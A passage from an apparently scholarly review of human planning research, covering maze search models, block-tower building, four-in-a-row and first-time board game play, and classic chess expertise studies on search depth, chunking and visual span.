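A perceptual error could also produce the preference. Suppose a is 1, b is 3 and the rooms are ten steps apart. A player might see the six tiles in each room correctly but judge the total to be 10 instead of 12. Whichever room the player searches first would then seem to have a 6/10, or 60%, chance of containing the exit. Starting with the compact room would appear to take 5 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 13 = 10.8 steps, and starting with the long room 5 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 11 = 11.2. The number model changes both the rooms' sizes and the total, so it can produce this error, although Kryven and colleagues describe it as indifferent between the rooms.

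People may also care about more than the average number of steps. With the same distances, the possible routes are as follows.

| First room | Steps if the exit is in the compact room | Steps if the exit is in the long room | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 10 + 3 = 18 | 12 |
| Long | 5 + 10 + 1 = 16 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 12 |

Starting with the compact room offers a chance of finishing in 6 steps, at the risk of needing 18. Someone who perceives the difference between 6 and 8 steps as larger than the difference between 16 and 18 would take that risk, even after working out both routes to the end. This is a plausible way to misjudge routes, because people's estimates of numbers generally become less precise as the numbers grow.

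### Larger mazes

The second experiment provides better evidence that people plan ahead. It had 100 participants and 23 mazes with 4 to 10 rooms each. At the first choice in each maze, every direction led to a room of the same size after the same number of steps. Someone using a one-step rule would therefore have no preference, but a planner would prefer one direction because the directions led to different rooms later.

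The probability-weighted planner fit participants' choices better than the best one-step rule, by 262 log-likelihood units. Participants made about 70 decisions each, so the planner typically assigned their choices a probability about 4% higher than that rule did. Its correlation with people's choices was also 0.2 to 0.5 higher than that of any one-step rule.

This planner has no discount factor, yet it had the highest correlation of any planner in the second experiment. Kryven and colleagues' first reason for believing that people have a limited planning horizon is still that the best-fitting models all include discounting. That describes the main results of the first experiment better than those of the second.

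The success of probability weighting does not count strongly against a short horizon either, because in large mazes it works much like discounting. The average fitted value of β, which sets the amount of distortion, was 0.35 in the second experiment. If the next room holds a tenth of the remaining tiles, the player has a 90% chance of having to keep searching. A β of 0.35 gives that chance a weight of only 0.63, as if the player had multiplied all later costs by a discount factor of 0.70. When there are many rooms, the chance of having to continue is usually high, so the distortion usually makes later costs count for less.

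The first experiment shows the same overlap. When the *Adventures* analysis fitted probability weighting alone, the median β was 0.7, so people seemed to overweight small probabilities. Adding discounting to the model raised the median β to 1.14, a slight distortion in the opposite direction. Discounting apparently explained some of the behaviour that probability weighting had explained in the simpler model.

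The researchers' emphasis has changed over time. *Unpacking the computations of human spatial search under uncertainty* (Yu, Kryven and colleagues, 2021) reported that probability weighting was particularly helpful in predicting individuals' choices. *Planning ahead in spatial search* (Kryven, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2022) found that probability weighting, discounting or both best explained most people's behavior. The 2024 paper emphasizes the planning horizon more, but acknowledges that the two models overlap and does not rule out errors in perceiving numbers or probabilities. These studies used the same task and share some researchers, so they are not independent replications.

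### Thinking time

If a higher discount factor means a longer planning horizon, people with higher discount factors should think longer before their first move and spend less time on later decisions. Kryven and colleagues found both effects in the second experiment. According to their regression, a person with a discount factor of 1 would take about 0.53 seconds longer over the first decision than someone with a factor of 0, and about 0.13 seconds less over each later one.

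People with more precise number perception took longer to decide. Each additional bit of capacity in the number model was associated with an extra 0.09 seconds on the first decision and 0.03 seconds on later ones. This makes sense if some people counted tiles while others estimated them at a glance. But in the model that combines discounting with probability weighting, people with less accurate probability weights also took longer. We would expect the opposite if careful thought made people more accurate.

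All of these relationships are weak. The regression on discount factor and softmax temperature explains less than 1% of the variation in first-decision times. It also treats more than 2,300 decision times as independent, although they come from only 100 people with one fitted discount factor each. This makes the results look more certain than they are.

An earlier study, *Thinking and Guessing* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2017), gives more direct evidence that people do not plan the whole search at the start. The researchers timed people's moves in 12 similar mazes. The first move took longest, but people also paused when they looked into a room and did not find the exit. They paused longer than when the exit came into view, and longer than the researchers would expect if people were only checking whether it was there. Participants seem to have done some of their planning along the way.

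The study's optimal model maximised the information gained from the search. On average, only 84% of an individual's moves were optimal, but following the most common move at every point led to the optimal route in all 12 mazes. Individual mistakes in these mazes therefore largely cancelled out, unlike the consistent preference for nearby rooms in the later experiments.

### Short horizon or impatience

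The fitted discount factor may also reflect a dislike of delay. An impatient person can look to the end of a maze and still prefer a route that might finish sooner. In the maze with the compact and long rooms, this person would start with the compact room for the chance of finishing in 6 steps. They would probably make their first move more quickly too, so the relationship between discounting and decision times does not distinguish impatience from a short horizon.

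People sometimes prefer to get part of a task done early when planning is easy. *Pre-crastination and path planning* describes pre-crastination as the tendency to start or complete tasks as soon as possible, even at the expense of extra physical effort. Richter (2015), in *Pre-crastination*, discusses the original experiments, in which people chose one of two buckets to carry to a target. They often took the nearer bucket, although they then had to carry it further. They could very likely foresee the longer walk. A similar urge could make people visit nearby rooms first, but it would not by itself explain the choice between the compact and long rooms, which were equally far away.

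Researchers could measure people's impatience separately and compare it with their choices in the maze. *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks* found that people who discounted delayed rewards heavily in one task tended to do so in others. The correlation was 0.79 between a verbal and a nonverbal task that both used short delays. If discounting in the maze reflects the same dislike of delay, the people who discount most in these tasks should have the lowest discount factors in the maze.

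Such a correlation would need careful interpretation. For example, the bandit study *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* found that people who discounted more showed a smaller increase in information-seeking when they had six choices left instead of one. This was because they chose the less familiar machine more often when they had only one choice left. With six choices left, information-seeking was unrelated to discounting.

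An experiment could also remove the benefit of finishing early by keeping everyone in each maze for the same length of time. People who simply disliked delay would then have less reason to favour the compact room, but people with a short horizon would still favour it. Giving participants a second task to do at the same time would test Gabaix and Laibson's noisy-foresight theory, which predicts that the distraction would make people appear to discount more.

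Paying people more for shorter routes might also reduce mistakes that come from impatience. In the 2017 study, half the participants could earn a bonus for using few steps, but they did not choose optimal moves significantly more often than the others. However, only the best 20% received the bonus, so many participants may have thought they had little chance of earning it.

### Misjudged distances

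People in a maze could misjudge distances as well as numbers of tiles. Kryven and colleagues note that larger studies of everyday travel have found that people rarely take the shortest route. This could be because people misjudge distances, but they might also not know every route, or prefer one that is simpler or more pleasant.

Participants in the maze task could see the whole layout. Once they had chosen a room, they almost always took a direct path to it, and *Adventures* classed fewer than 1% of moves as deviations. They could evidently find a short path between two places, but they may still have misjudged its length when comparing it with the path to another room.

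A different maze experiment also suggests that distance perception is not the main problem. In *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019), most people who could see the maze and knew their destination followed one of the optimal paths. When people did not know which of the possible destinations was correct, they tended to explore the nearest one next. People who could not see the layout usually headed straight towards the destination, which led almost all of them into a dead end in one maze. That mistake came from missing information, so it provides little evidence about limits on planning or perception.

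The number model is an imperfect test of distance errors because it assumes that people judge the length of a corridor as they would judge a number of objects. They may instead see the corridor as a single length and make different errors. Writing the number of steps beside each corridor would remove most of the uncertainty about its length. If people still went to nearby rooms too often, it would be hard to attribute this to misjudged distances.

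### Building block towers

In the maze, the consequences of a move are easy to predict once the player has judged the distances and sizes. A tower builder must also predict whether the tower will stand, and an error in that prediction can spoil a plan however far ahead the builder looks. *Overhang Tower* (Shen, Li and Zhu, 2026) studied planning and prediction together in a task in which 81 people tried to build towers that extended as far sideways as possible.

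Each participant built 20 six-block towers on a computer. The first block was already in place, and participants could see the shapes and order of the others. Their score was the distance from the tower's centre line to its furthest edge, but they scored nothing if the tower fell at any stage. Before placing a block, they could see whether the position was allowed, but not whether the tower would stand.

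Pushing each block out as far as possible soon makes the tower unstable, so the task rewards planning. A better builder may first place a counterweight, which adds nothing to the score but allows a later block to extend further. In one problem, a nearly optimal tower had an overhang of 2.4, while the best human result was 1.94.

The researchers gave 43 participants five seconds to place each block and the other 38 as long as they liked.

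| Measure | Five seconds per block | No time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average decision time per block | 2.5 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
| Towers that stayed up | 70% | 68% |
| Average overhang of those towers | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| Order dependency | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Average score per tower | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The order dependency of a finished tower is the proportion of possible building orders in which it would have collapsed during construction. For example, if 5 of 20 possible orders lead to a collapse, the order dependency is 0.25.

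People with more time built towers with larger overhangs and higher order dependency, although their overall scores were not significantly higher. The researchers take this as evidence that time pressure reduces planning. But someone with only five seconds to position a block with a mouse has good reason to leave a margin for error, and simple, cautious towers have low order dependency even when the builder plans them carefully.

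Comparing participants with simulated builders gives a rough estimate of how far ahead people planned. A simulated builder that considered only the next block scored 0.52 on average, one that looked two blocks ahead scored 0.91, and one that looked three blocks ahead scored 1.18. Participants in both groups did much better than the one-block builder, which suggests that they looked further than the next block. The researchers conclude that time pressure shortens people's planning horizons but does not eliminate planning.

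We cannot tell from the scores exactly how far ahead people looked, because someone who looks three blocks ahead but often misjudges stability could also score 0.91. The two groups differed by only 0.07, which is less than the reported uncertainty of ±0.10 in the two-block builder's score. The researchers also did not test whether the simulated builders would place individual blocks where people did, because the calculation was too large.

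Shen and colleagues tested two models of how people might predict whether a tower will stand. One simulates the tower 50 times with small random changes to the blocks' positions, gravity and friction, and counts how often it stays up. The other is a neural network that learned to recognise stable towers from 200,000 pictures. The simulation matched people's placements slightly better at first, but the network did better as the towers grew. The researchers conclude that people switch from mental simulation to visual cues when simulation becomes too difficult. *Integrating heuristic and simulation-based reasoning in intuitive physics* also argues that people use both methods, based on their judgements about whether a balance beam will fall.

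The change in fit could have another cause. The analysis treats each placement as a sign that the participant expected the tower to stand, but some participants may have knowingly taken a risk. Most of the towers did stand, so a model that accurately identifies stable towers will tend to fit the placements well. The network was 97.5% accurate on towers outside its training set. The simulation's predictions become less certain for taller towers, because its random changes have a larger combined effect. The network could therefore start to fit better than the simulation as towers get taller, even if people used the same method throughout.

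Shen and colleagues say that researchers still need to separate errors in physical prediction from errors in planning. They could do this by telling participants whether the tower would stand with the next block in its current position. Participants would then be less likely to misjudge that placement, but would still have to work out how it affected the rest of the tower.

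## Experiments with unfamiliar board games

The rules of a board game determine exactly what each move does, whereas someone stacking blocks has to guess whether the tower will stand. *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* points out that people can explore the whole decision tree of the two-step task. Most board games have decision trees too large to explore fully, and players can choose a bad move because of a short planning horizon or a perceptual limit.

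In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) taught people a new game and fitted a model that includes both limits. With practice, people seemed to look further ahead and overlook fewer patterns. Collins and colleagues found that a model with only one step of lookahead best predicted the moves of people playing a game for the first time.

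### Four-in-a-row

Van Opheusden and colleagues used four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a four-by-nine board. The first to get four pieces in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line wins.

An earlier version of the paper, *Revealing the impact of expertise on human planning* (van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues, 2021), explains how the researchers estimated that the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. They calculated the number of possible piece arrangements, then sampled arrangements at random to see how many contained no completed line.

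To find the result of optimal play from a position, the researchers ran their search method without noise or pruning for up to 200,000 rounds and counted any position still unresolved as a draw.

### How the model chooses a move

The model's heuristic value function counts five features: how close the pieces are to the centre, adjacent pairs, separated pairs, lines of three and lines of four. Pairs and threes count only if there is room to complete the line. The model subtracts the opponent's weighted total from the player's own. Another parameter changes the weight of patterns belonging to the player whose turn it is. That player can complete a line of three immediately, whereas the other player's line may be blocked first.

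Suppose a pair is worth 1 and a line of three is worth 4. If black has two pairs and white has one line of three, the position is worth 2 − 4 = −2 to black, before any adjustment for whose turn it is. A black player who overlooks the line of three will value the position at 2 and may not see the danger.

Before the search, the model leaves out each individual pattern with the same probability. It then values the position after each legal move, adding a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and prunes any move whose value falls too far below the best move's.

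Best-first search then takes the opponent's replies into account. Suppose black's two remaining moves look worth 2.3 and 1.8. The model examines white's replies to the first and finds positions worth 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2 to black. White would choose the reply that leaves black with 0.3, so the first move is now worth 0.3, and the model examines the second move next. After each round, the search has a fixed chance of stopping. The model then plays the move with the highest value. On a small proportion of turns, it skips these steps and moves at random.

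The model checks whether a move has ended the game only after pruning, so it can discard a winning move if it has omitted the completed line of four. This lets the model reproduce a mistake that people make.

Planning depth in these studies is the length of the line of play that looks best when the search stops, averaged over 5,482 positions from real games. It counts both players' moves, so a depth of six means three moves by each side.

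### How well the model predicts people

In the first experiment, 40 people played against each other with no time limit. The researchers fitted the model's ten parameters to each person and tested it on moves they had not used for fitting. The model predicted 40.8% of these moves correctly. If 20 squares are empty, a random guess is right 5% of the time.

The researchers also compared the model with 22 alternatives, many of which lacked one of its parts. The table shows some results from the 2021 version, where a score closer to zero is better.

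| Model | Log-likelihood per move |
|---|---|
| Full model | −1.95 |
| Same fixed depth on every branch | −1.94 |
| No search beyond the next move | −1.98 |
| No feature omission | −2.00 |
| No pruning | −2.00 |
| No noise in the values | −2.06 |
| Lines of three ignored | −2.21 |

Removing the search from the model reduces the probability it typically gives to a person's actual move by only about 3%, while leaving out lines of three reduces it by about 23%. The best-looking move is often the same with or without a search, so most moves provide little evidence about how far ahead people look.

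Search matters more in certain positions. In one example, the move the model rates highest without searching loses, while the one it rates highest after searching leads to a draw. The difference depends on a forced sequence of ten moves. The results don't show which method of search people use, since a model that searches every branch to the same depth predicts their moves as well as one that uses best-first search.

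In another experiment, the researchers fitted the model to 40 people's games and then used it to predict their choices in a separate task, where they chose between two moves in a difficult position. The model predicted 58.6% of their choices, compared with 50% for guessing. It was also about 3.6 percentage points more accurate than predictions that assumed ideal play with random choices between equally good moves, so it had captured some of the ways people's preferences differ from optimal play.

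People also found it hard to tell the model's play from human play. Thirty observers each played against the model for an hour. The next day they watched 180 short videos of games, half between people and half between copies of the model, and identified only 55.4% correctly.

#### Thinking time and gaze

If people search as the model does, they should take longer over moves that require more search. To predict thinking time, the researchers added a rule that ended the search when the preferred move had stayed the same for 50 rounds. The correlation between predicted and actual times averaged a modest 0.35 across participants, but the researchers had fitted the model's parameters only to their choices of move.

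They also tracked the eye movements of ten people while they played. People tended to look at the squares that the model searched, with an average correlation of 0.54. Squares up to seven moves ahead in the model's highest-rated line helped to predict where people looked, although nearer moves helped most. This suggests that people sometimes consider moves well beyond the next one. However, a player may also look at a square because it is part of an interesting pattern, without imagining the moves that lead to it.

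Eye movements also provide some evidence for feature omission. In five positions the researchers show, a player failed to complete or block a line of four, and the model could explain the mistake well only by omitting a pattern. In four of them, the player never looked at the crucial square, and in the fifth it was not the player's main focus. These are selected examples from a small group, but they are hard to explain by a short horizon because the win or loss was only one move away.

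### What changes with practice

Thirty people then played against computer opponents in five sessions, no more than two days apart, for a total of about three and a half hours. The computer chose stronger or weaker opponents according to their results. People with this much practice count as experts in the study, but they had far less experience than an expert chess player.

Participants' playing strength rose by about 90 points between the first and last sessions on the Elo scale, which is based on game results. By the usual formula, a player with that advantage should score about 63% against the weaker player, counting a draw as half a win. Participants' estimated planning depth also rose by about one move, and they omitted fewer features.

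The quality of the participants' feature weights, measured as the correlation between the model's quick estimates and the true results under optimal play, fell slightly over the five sessions. Participants had apparently not learned better values for the patterns.

People also played slightly faster in later sessions, so the increase in depth did not come from thinking longer. But their pay did not depend on how well they played, and those who became more interested in the game may have tried harder.

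The researchers found a similar pattern among people playing a version of the game on their phones. From more than 1.2 million users, they randomly selected 1,000 who had played at least 100 games. The table compares the changes estimated from the fitted trends between the first and fifth laboratory sessions, and between the first 20 and last 20 of the 100 games on the app.

| Measure | Laboratory | Mobile app |
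|---|---|---|
| Playing strength | About 90 points higher | About 90 points higher |
| Planning depth | About 1.0 move deeper | About 0.9 moves deeper |
| Feature omission | About 5 percentage points lower | About 2 percentage points lower |
| Correlation with true values | About 0.03 lower | About 0.05 higher |

The app users' weights did improve, perhaps because the users had more to learn. The weights' correlation with the true values began at 0.48, compared with 0.53 in the laboratory. The sample left out anyone who gave up before 100 games, so it may not represent how most people learn.

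### Where the 90 points came from

The researchers attribute 36 of the 90 points in the laboratory to greater planning depth, 46 to fewer omissions, and a loss of 6.6 to the feature weights. These figures add up to only about 75 points.

The supplement to the 2021 version shows why. Within each session, the researchers used a regression to estimate how playing strength varied with the three measures. Each additional move of depth was associated with 33.9 more points, and each one-percentage-point decrease in the omission rate with 8.2 more. They then multiplied each slope by the measure's average change between the first and last sessions. Depth, for example, rose by just over one move, which gives 36 points.

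The three results are therefore predictions, and they need not add up to the measured gain. The measures together explain 56.7% of the variation in playing strength, so other differences between players probably matter too. The gain of 90 points also has a standard error of 26, which is larger than the missing 15 points.

The calculation assumes that one more move of planning depth makes the same difference when a player improves as it does between two players. This could be wrong if, for example, people who plan deeply are also more motivated. The estimates for depth and omissions have standard errors of 11 and 12 points, so the study does not establish that one mattered more than the other.

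In every alternative model that allowed the comparison, stronger players had greater planning depth and fewer omissions, but the size of the relationship varied. The correlation between playing strength and depth was 0.61 in the main model and only 0.24 in one that allowed people to overlook some types of pattern more often than others.

### More time without stronger play

If planning depth measures how much people think, it should increase when they have more time. The researchers tested this by giving 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, depending on the game. Estimated depth rose by about 0.6 moves between the shortest and longest limits, but people did not play better.

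According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns when they had more time. The omission rate was about 4 percentage points higher in the 20-second games than in the 5-second games. By the slopes from the training experiment, the greater depth should add about 21 Elo points and the additional omissions should subtract about 34. The two changes could therefore cancel out, although the researchers did not find out why more time would make people less attentive.

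People may simply have concentrated less when they were not in a hurry. They used only a small part of the longer time limits, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people play when they think for 20 seconds. The model may also have overestimated depth and offset this with a higher omission rate. The researchers looked for such a trade-off and found none that would explain their results. However, they could not run the usual test, simulating players with known parameters and trying to recover them, because it would have taken too much computing time.

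### How far ahead players really look

The model matches most people best with a planning depth of four to six moves. Van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that this is more than participants said they planned and more than earlier studies found, and they give two reasons for caution.

The first is that random errors build up along a line of play. In the model, a player has a fairly definite plan for the next few moves and only a vague one for later moves, so someone with a depth of six plans the sixth move less carefully than the first.

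The other reason is the rule for ending the search. The main model stops at random, so it often keeps searching after its choice has settled. A person would probably stop sooner. If one player finds a good move after looking three moves ahead and plays it, and another finds the same move but looks six moves ahead before playing it, researchers cannot tell from their choices which of them looked further.

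Estimated depth fell when the researchers added the rule that stops the search once the preferred move has stayed the same for a set number of rounds. The size of the fall depends on that number, which the researchers cannot determine from players' choices alone. But stronger players had greater depth across the range of values the researchers tried. The study is thus better evidence that depth increases with practice than that people look four to six moves ahead.

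Work by Collins and colleagues gives another reason not to take the search literally. Their general version of this model, built for many games, evaluated about 31,000 positions per move on average. Participants in the training experiment took about five seconds per move, so they surely did not examine that many positions. The search may approximate the results of a person's thinking without describing each step.

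### Sharper perception and deeper search

Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that better perception may allow people to search more deeply. A player who recognises important patterns quickly can evaluate more positions in the same time. *Searching for answers (2023)*, a commentary on the study, places it in a long debate about whether expertise comes mainly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead.

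To test the idea, the researchers showed 19 people from the training experiment and 19 newcomers a series of positions for 10 seconds each, and asked them to rebuild each one from memory. The trained players missed fewer pieces and got fewer colours wrong. In one position, 84% of them correctly rebuilt a line of three, compared with 42% of the newcomers.

The trained players took longer overall, so they may have been more careful. But they rebuilt the patterns that matter in the game more accurately in about the same time as the others, and they tended to place them earlier. This fits the suggestion that practice had changed what they noticed.

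The trained players' overall memory advantage was no larger for positions from real games than for scrambled ones, so it may partly reflect a general difference between the groups. The trained players knew the game, while the newcomers had heard only that they would be memorising patterns of squares and circles. The researchers also had no memory scores from before training. A stronger test would be to train one group to find lines of three quickly, without playing the game, and then measure whether their planning depth increased.

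### Playing a game for the first time

Participants in the training experiment played the same game for hours, but Collins and colleagues wanted to know how people think before they have any experience with a game. They used 121 games that differ in board size, the number of pieces needed in a row and other rules. More than 1,000 people took part.

In their main model, the player considers each legal move and goes no further. The value of a move is

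2ᵃ + 2ᵇ + 2ᶜ.

a is the length of the line the move would create, and b is the length of the line the opponent would create by moving there, minus one half. The last term gives a small advantage to squares near the centre, with c between 0 and 1. Winning moves count as one piece longer, and the player does not subtract the half when blocking a win.

In a game that requires four in a row, making a line of three adds 2³ = 8 to a move's value, while stopping the opponent from making one adds 2²·⁵, or about 5.7. With a softmax temperature of 1, the simulated player makes the line about nine times out of ten if neither move does anything else and both squares are equally central. Blocking an immediate win adds 16 and winning adds 32, so the simulated player rarely misses either.

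To test it, the researchers had 302 people play against each other online. Each person played tic-tac-toe and five unfamiliar games from a selection of 40, once each. They had no time limit and received 50 cents for each win, so they had time and a reason to think ahead.

Over 9,892 moves, the one-step model predicted people's moves better than both a random player and the deeper model based on four-in-a-row, which looks about five moves ahead. It typically gave people's moves a probability about 67% higher than the deeper model did and about twice as high as the random player did. When the researchers combined the three models, the one-step model had the largest share in 37 of the 41 games and for 259 of the 302 players.

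A separate group watched recorded games and indicated where the player should move next. The one-step model again came closest to their answers. The deeper model matched their answers less well than random choice did, partly because it strongly favoured moves that would not occur to a beginner.

#### Exceptions

The one-step model did less well in tic-tac-toe, which most participants already knew, and in some games where completing a line loses. In the losing-line games, a beginner can't rely on the usual habit of building lines and may have to think about which moves will still be safe later.

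Towards the end of games, models that looked further ahead predicted people's moves about as well as the one-step model. Collins and colleagues suggest that people may try harder then, or may find it easier to look ahead because there are fewer legal moves. For example, if five squares are empty, there are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible sequences of three moves, compared with 6,840 if 20 are empty. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs a separate test.

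People also sometimes missed a winning or blocking move on a crowded board, even when both models clearly favoured it. Neither model includes feature omission, so these mistakes may be perceptual.

#### Imagining a whole game

People who choose moves one step at a time can still think about how a game will end. In another experiment, 238 people read the rules of new games and judged how likely each player was to win. Their average judgements had a correlation of 0.90 with the predictions of a model that simulates about six complete games, in which both players choose every move with one-step lookahead. The correlation for the deeper model was 0.81.

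People may therefore imagine distant positions without searching for the best way to reach them. This also takes much less work, since the one-step model evaluated about 57 positions per move and the deeper model evaluated about 500 times as many. Where the researchers could estimate the result of optimal play, the one-step model was right about 75% of games, compared with 69% for people and 92% for the deeper model. Shallow thinking can thus be a sensible use of effort for someone deciding whether a game is fair or worth playing.

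### Whether experience explains the difference

Collins and colleagues studied people's first attempts at a game, while van Opheusden and colleagues studied repeated play. This difference in experience could explain why the two studies reached different conclusions. A beginner has to work out which patterns matter, and may have little attention left for looking ahead. With practice, recognising patterns takes less effort and deeper search becomes easier.

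But experience is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The mobile players already had an estimated depth of about 5.4 in their first 20 games, and it rose by less than one move over the next 80. If beginners look only one move ahead, most of the increase would have to happen within a few games.

The two studies also set up the deeper model differently. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted theirs to each person and let it prune moves and miss patterns. Collins and colleagues used the same settings for everyone and left out both features, so their deeper model played better than most people. It may have predicted people's moves poorly because it made too few mistakes, and not only because it looked too far ahead.

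The results are closer when the models differ only in search. In four-in-a-row, a model limited to one-step lookahead predicted people's choices almost as well as the full model. This agrees with Collins and colleagues' finding that one-step lookahead explains many ordinary moves, but people may still search deeper in positions where considering only the next move is misleading.

The four-by-nine game is one of the 121 that Collins and colleagues created, which means researchers could test the role of experience directly. They could fit the same models to people's first game of four-in-a-row and to their later ones, using positions where a one-step player and a deeper planner would choose different moves. If experience is the explanation, people should start with the one-step player's moves and gradually switch to the deeper planner's.

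## Laboratory studies of chess players

Strong chess players have practised far longer than the people in the four-in-a-row training experiment, who practised for a few hours. Psychologists have studied chess players since the 1940s to find out what changes with years of practice. Some argue that stronger players mainly search deeper, and others that they mainly recognise more of what is on the board. Results from the earliest experiments supported the recognition view, but those experiments involved very few players.

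### Thinking aloud

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot began this research with a study published in 1946. He gave players an unfamiliar position, asked them to find the best move, and recorded what they said while they thought. He could then count the positions each player mentioned and see how far ahead they looked.

De Groot mainly compared grandmasters, who were among the best players in the world, with experts, who rank one class below masters. *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) lists de Groot's results for the position he used most, and results from a replication with 48 Swiss players. Depth counts each side's moves separately, as in four-in-a-row. Move quality runs from 0 for a losing move to 5 for a winning one.

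| Group | Players | Positions considered | Average depth | Greatest depth | Different first moves | Move quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Groot's grandmasters | 5 | 35 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| De Groot's masters | 2 | 93 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| De Groot's experts | 5 | 31 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| De Groot's weaker players | 2 | 43 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Swiss masters | 12 | 58 | 5.0 | 9.1 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
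| Swiss experts | 12 | 58 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Swiss Class A players | 12 | 57 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| Swiss Class B players | 12 | 34 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

The grandmasters De Groot studied chose much better moves than the experts, although they considered only a few more positions and looked only slightly further ahead. He concluded that players at these two levels search in much the same way.

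Five players per group are too few to support that conclusion. Players within each group varied so much that the difference between the groups' average numbers of positions considered has a standard error of about 13. Even if the grandmasters had considered 25 more positions than the experts on average, the difference would have been less than two standard errors.

Gobet studied 12 players at each skill level and found that average search depth rose by about 0.6 moves for every 200 Elo points. The number of positions searched and the greatest depth reached did not differ reliably between levels. The psychologist Neil Charness had earlier found an increase of about 0.5 moves among weaker players. Both increases are small, considering that a player with a 200-point advantage should score about 76%.

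The Swiss masters were also more selective, considering about half as many first moves as the Class A players. They spent 1.1 minutes familiarising themselves with the position before they started searching, compared with 4.2 minutes for Class B players. We would expect both results if masters recognise promising moves quickly.

Differences in search only partly explained who chose good moves. Players' ratings accounted for 29% of the variation in move quality, and still accounted for 18% after Gobet adjusted for search depth and the number of positions searched. But one position gives only a rough measure of how someone usually searches, so this adjustment probably removed only part of the effect of search.

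Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated the study more recently with 22 players and two positions (*Expertise in complex decision making*). Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the weaker players, and players at all levels searched much faster than those in earlier studies. The researchers still concluded that their results supported de Groot's overall view.

### Rebuilding a board from memory

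De Groot found a much larger difference when he showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Grandmasters and masters typically placed 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly, while weaker players did far worse.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested whether strong players simply have better memories by comparing recall of real middle-game positions with recall of positions in which the pieces had been scrambled at random. They had only three participants: a master, a Class A player and a beginner. After seeing a real position for five seconds, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the Class A player 8 and the beginner 4. With scrambled positions, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real ones.

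The master was not just remembering famous games. In a further test with nine positions from published games, he placed 83% of the pieces correctly in the four he recognised and 79% in the five he did not.

#### Chunks

Chase and Simon explained the master's advantage by proposing that players store familiar groups of pieces as single units, called chunks. If someone can hold seven items in mind, they can remember seven separate pieces, or 21 pieces in seven chunks of three.

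The researchers identified the chunks by measuring the time between placements as players rebuilt a board. When a player placed two pieces less than two seconds apart, the pieces were usually related, for example because one defended the other or they were neighbouring pawns. After longer gaps, consecutive pieces were related only slightly more often than expected by chance. Of the master's 77 chunks, 60 were rows or chains of pawns, common arrangements around a castled king, or clusters of pieces of the same colour.

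The master recalled more chunks than the weaker players, which did not fit the theory. If everyone has the same memory capacity, a master should recall larger chunks but no more of them. The master's first chunk in middle-game positions was larger, averaging 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 for the Class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. But he also recalled 7.7 chunks per position, compared with 5.7 and 5.3. Chase and Simon suggest that he may have linked chunks together or worked out where some pieces were likely to be.

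The study had only one player at each level, so it could not separate the effects of skill from differences between individuals. Later research has supported its main finding, with a small correction. *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players* (Reingold, Charness and colleagues, 2001) reports that later studies found a very slight advantage for experts even with scrambled positions, probably because these contain a few familiar chunks by chance. It also describes a study in which children who were good at chess remembered chess positions better than adult novices did, although the adults remembered more digits.

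Remembering a position is a different task from choosing a move. Chase and Simon argued that recognising a pattern brings good moves to mind, but their experiment did not test this. Years of play could improve both memory for positions and the ability to search, without the better memory causing the good moves.

### How much experts take in at once

Players may do poorly in the rebuilding task because they forget pieces or because they did not perceive them. Reingold and colleagues used two tasks that depend less on memory.

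In the first, 8 experts, 8 intermediate players and 16 novices watched a screen that alternated every second between two versions of a position, and had to find the one piece that differed. The computer tracked their gaze and showed only the pieces within a circle around the point where they were looking, replacing the others with grey blobs. It adjusted the circle's size until players found the change about as quickly as they could with the whole board visible. This size measures a player's visual span, the area from which they take in useful information while looking at one point.

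Experts had a much larger visual span than the other players for real positions, but not for scrambled ones. Players still had to remember each piece briefly, because the screen went blank for a tenth of a second between the two versions of the position.

In the second task, another 40 people looked at a fully visible three-by-three board and decided whether a piece was attacking the king. Experts answered in 0.86 seconds on average, intermediate players in 1.09 and novices in 1.21. Experts answered without moving their eyes from the centre of the board in 16% of trials, compared with about 2% to 3% for the other groups. When letters replaced the usual chess symbols, experts and intermediate players had to look at more places before answering, but novices did not. The advantage of experts and intermediate players therefore came at least partly from experience with chess diagrams.

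Neither task requires looking ahead, so a longer planning horizon cannot explain these results. They are good evidence that chess players differ in perception, although they don't show how much this contributes to choosing better moves. In *The perceptual aspect of skilled performance in chess*, Charness, Reingold and colleagues found a similar pattern when players chose moves. Across five positions, experts chose better moves faster than intermediate players, and looked at fewer places on the board.

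### A familiar solution that hides a better one

Recognising a pattern can also lead players to miss a better move. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet describe an experiment in which strong players had to find the quickest win in a position. All of them soon saw a well-known sequence that forces checkmate in five moves, but there was also a less familiar checkmate in three. When players missed the shorter one, the researchers moved one piece so that the familiar sequence no longer worked, and asked them to try again. Weaker players saw only the altered position.

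| Level | Found the short win when the familiar one was available | Found the short win when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| International masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C | Not tested | 0% |

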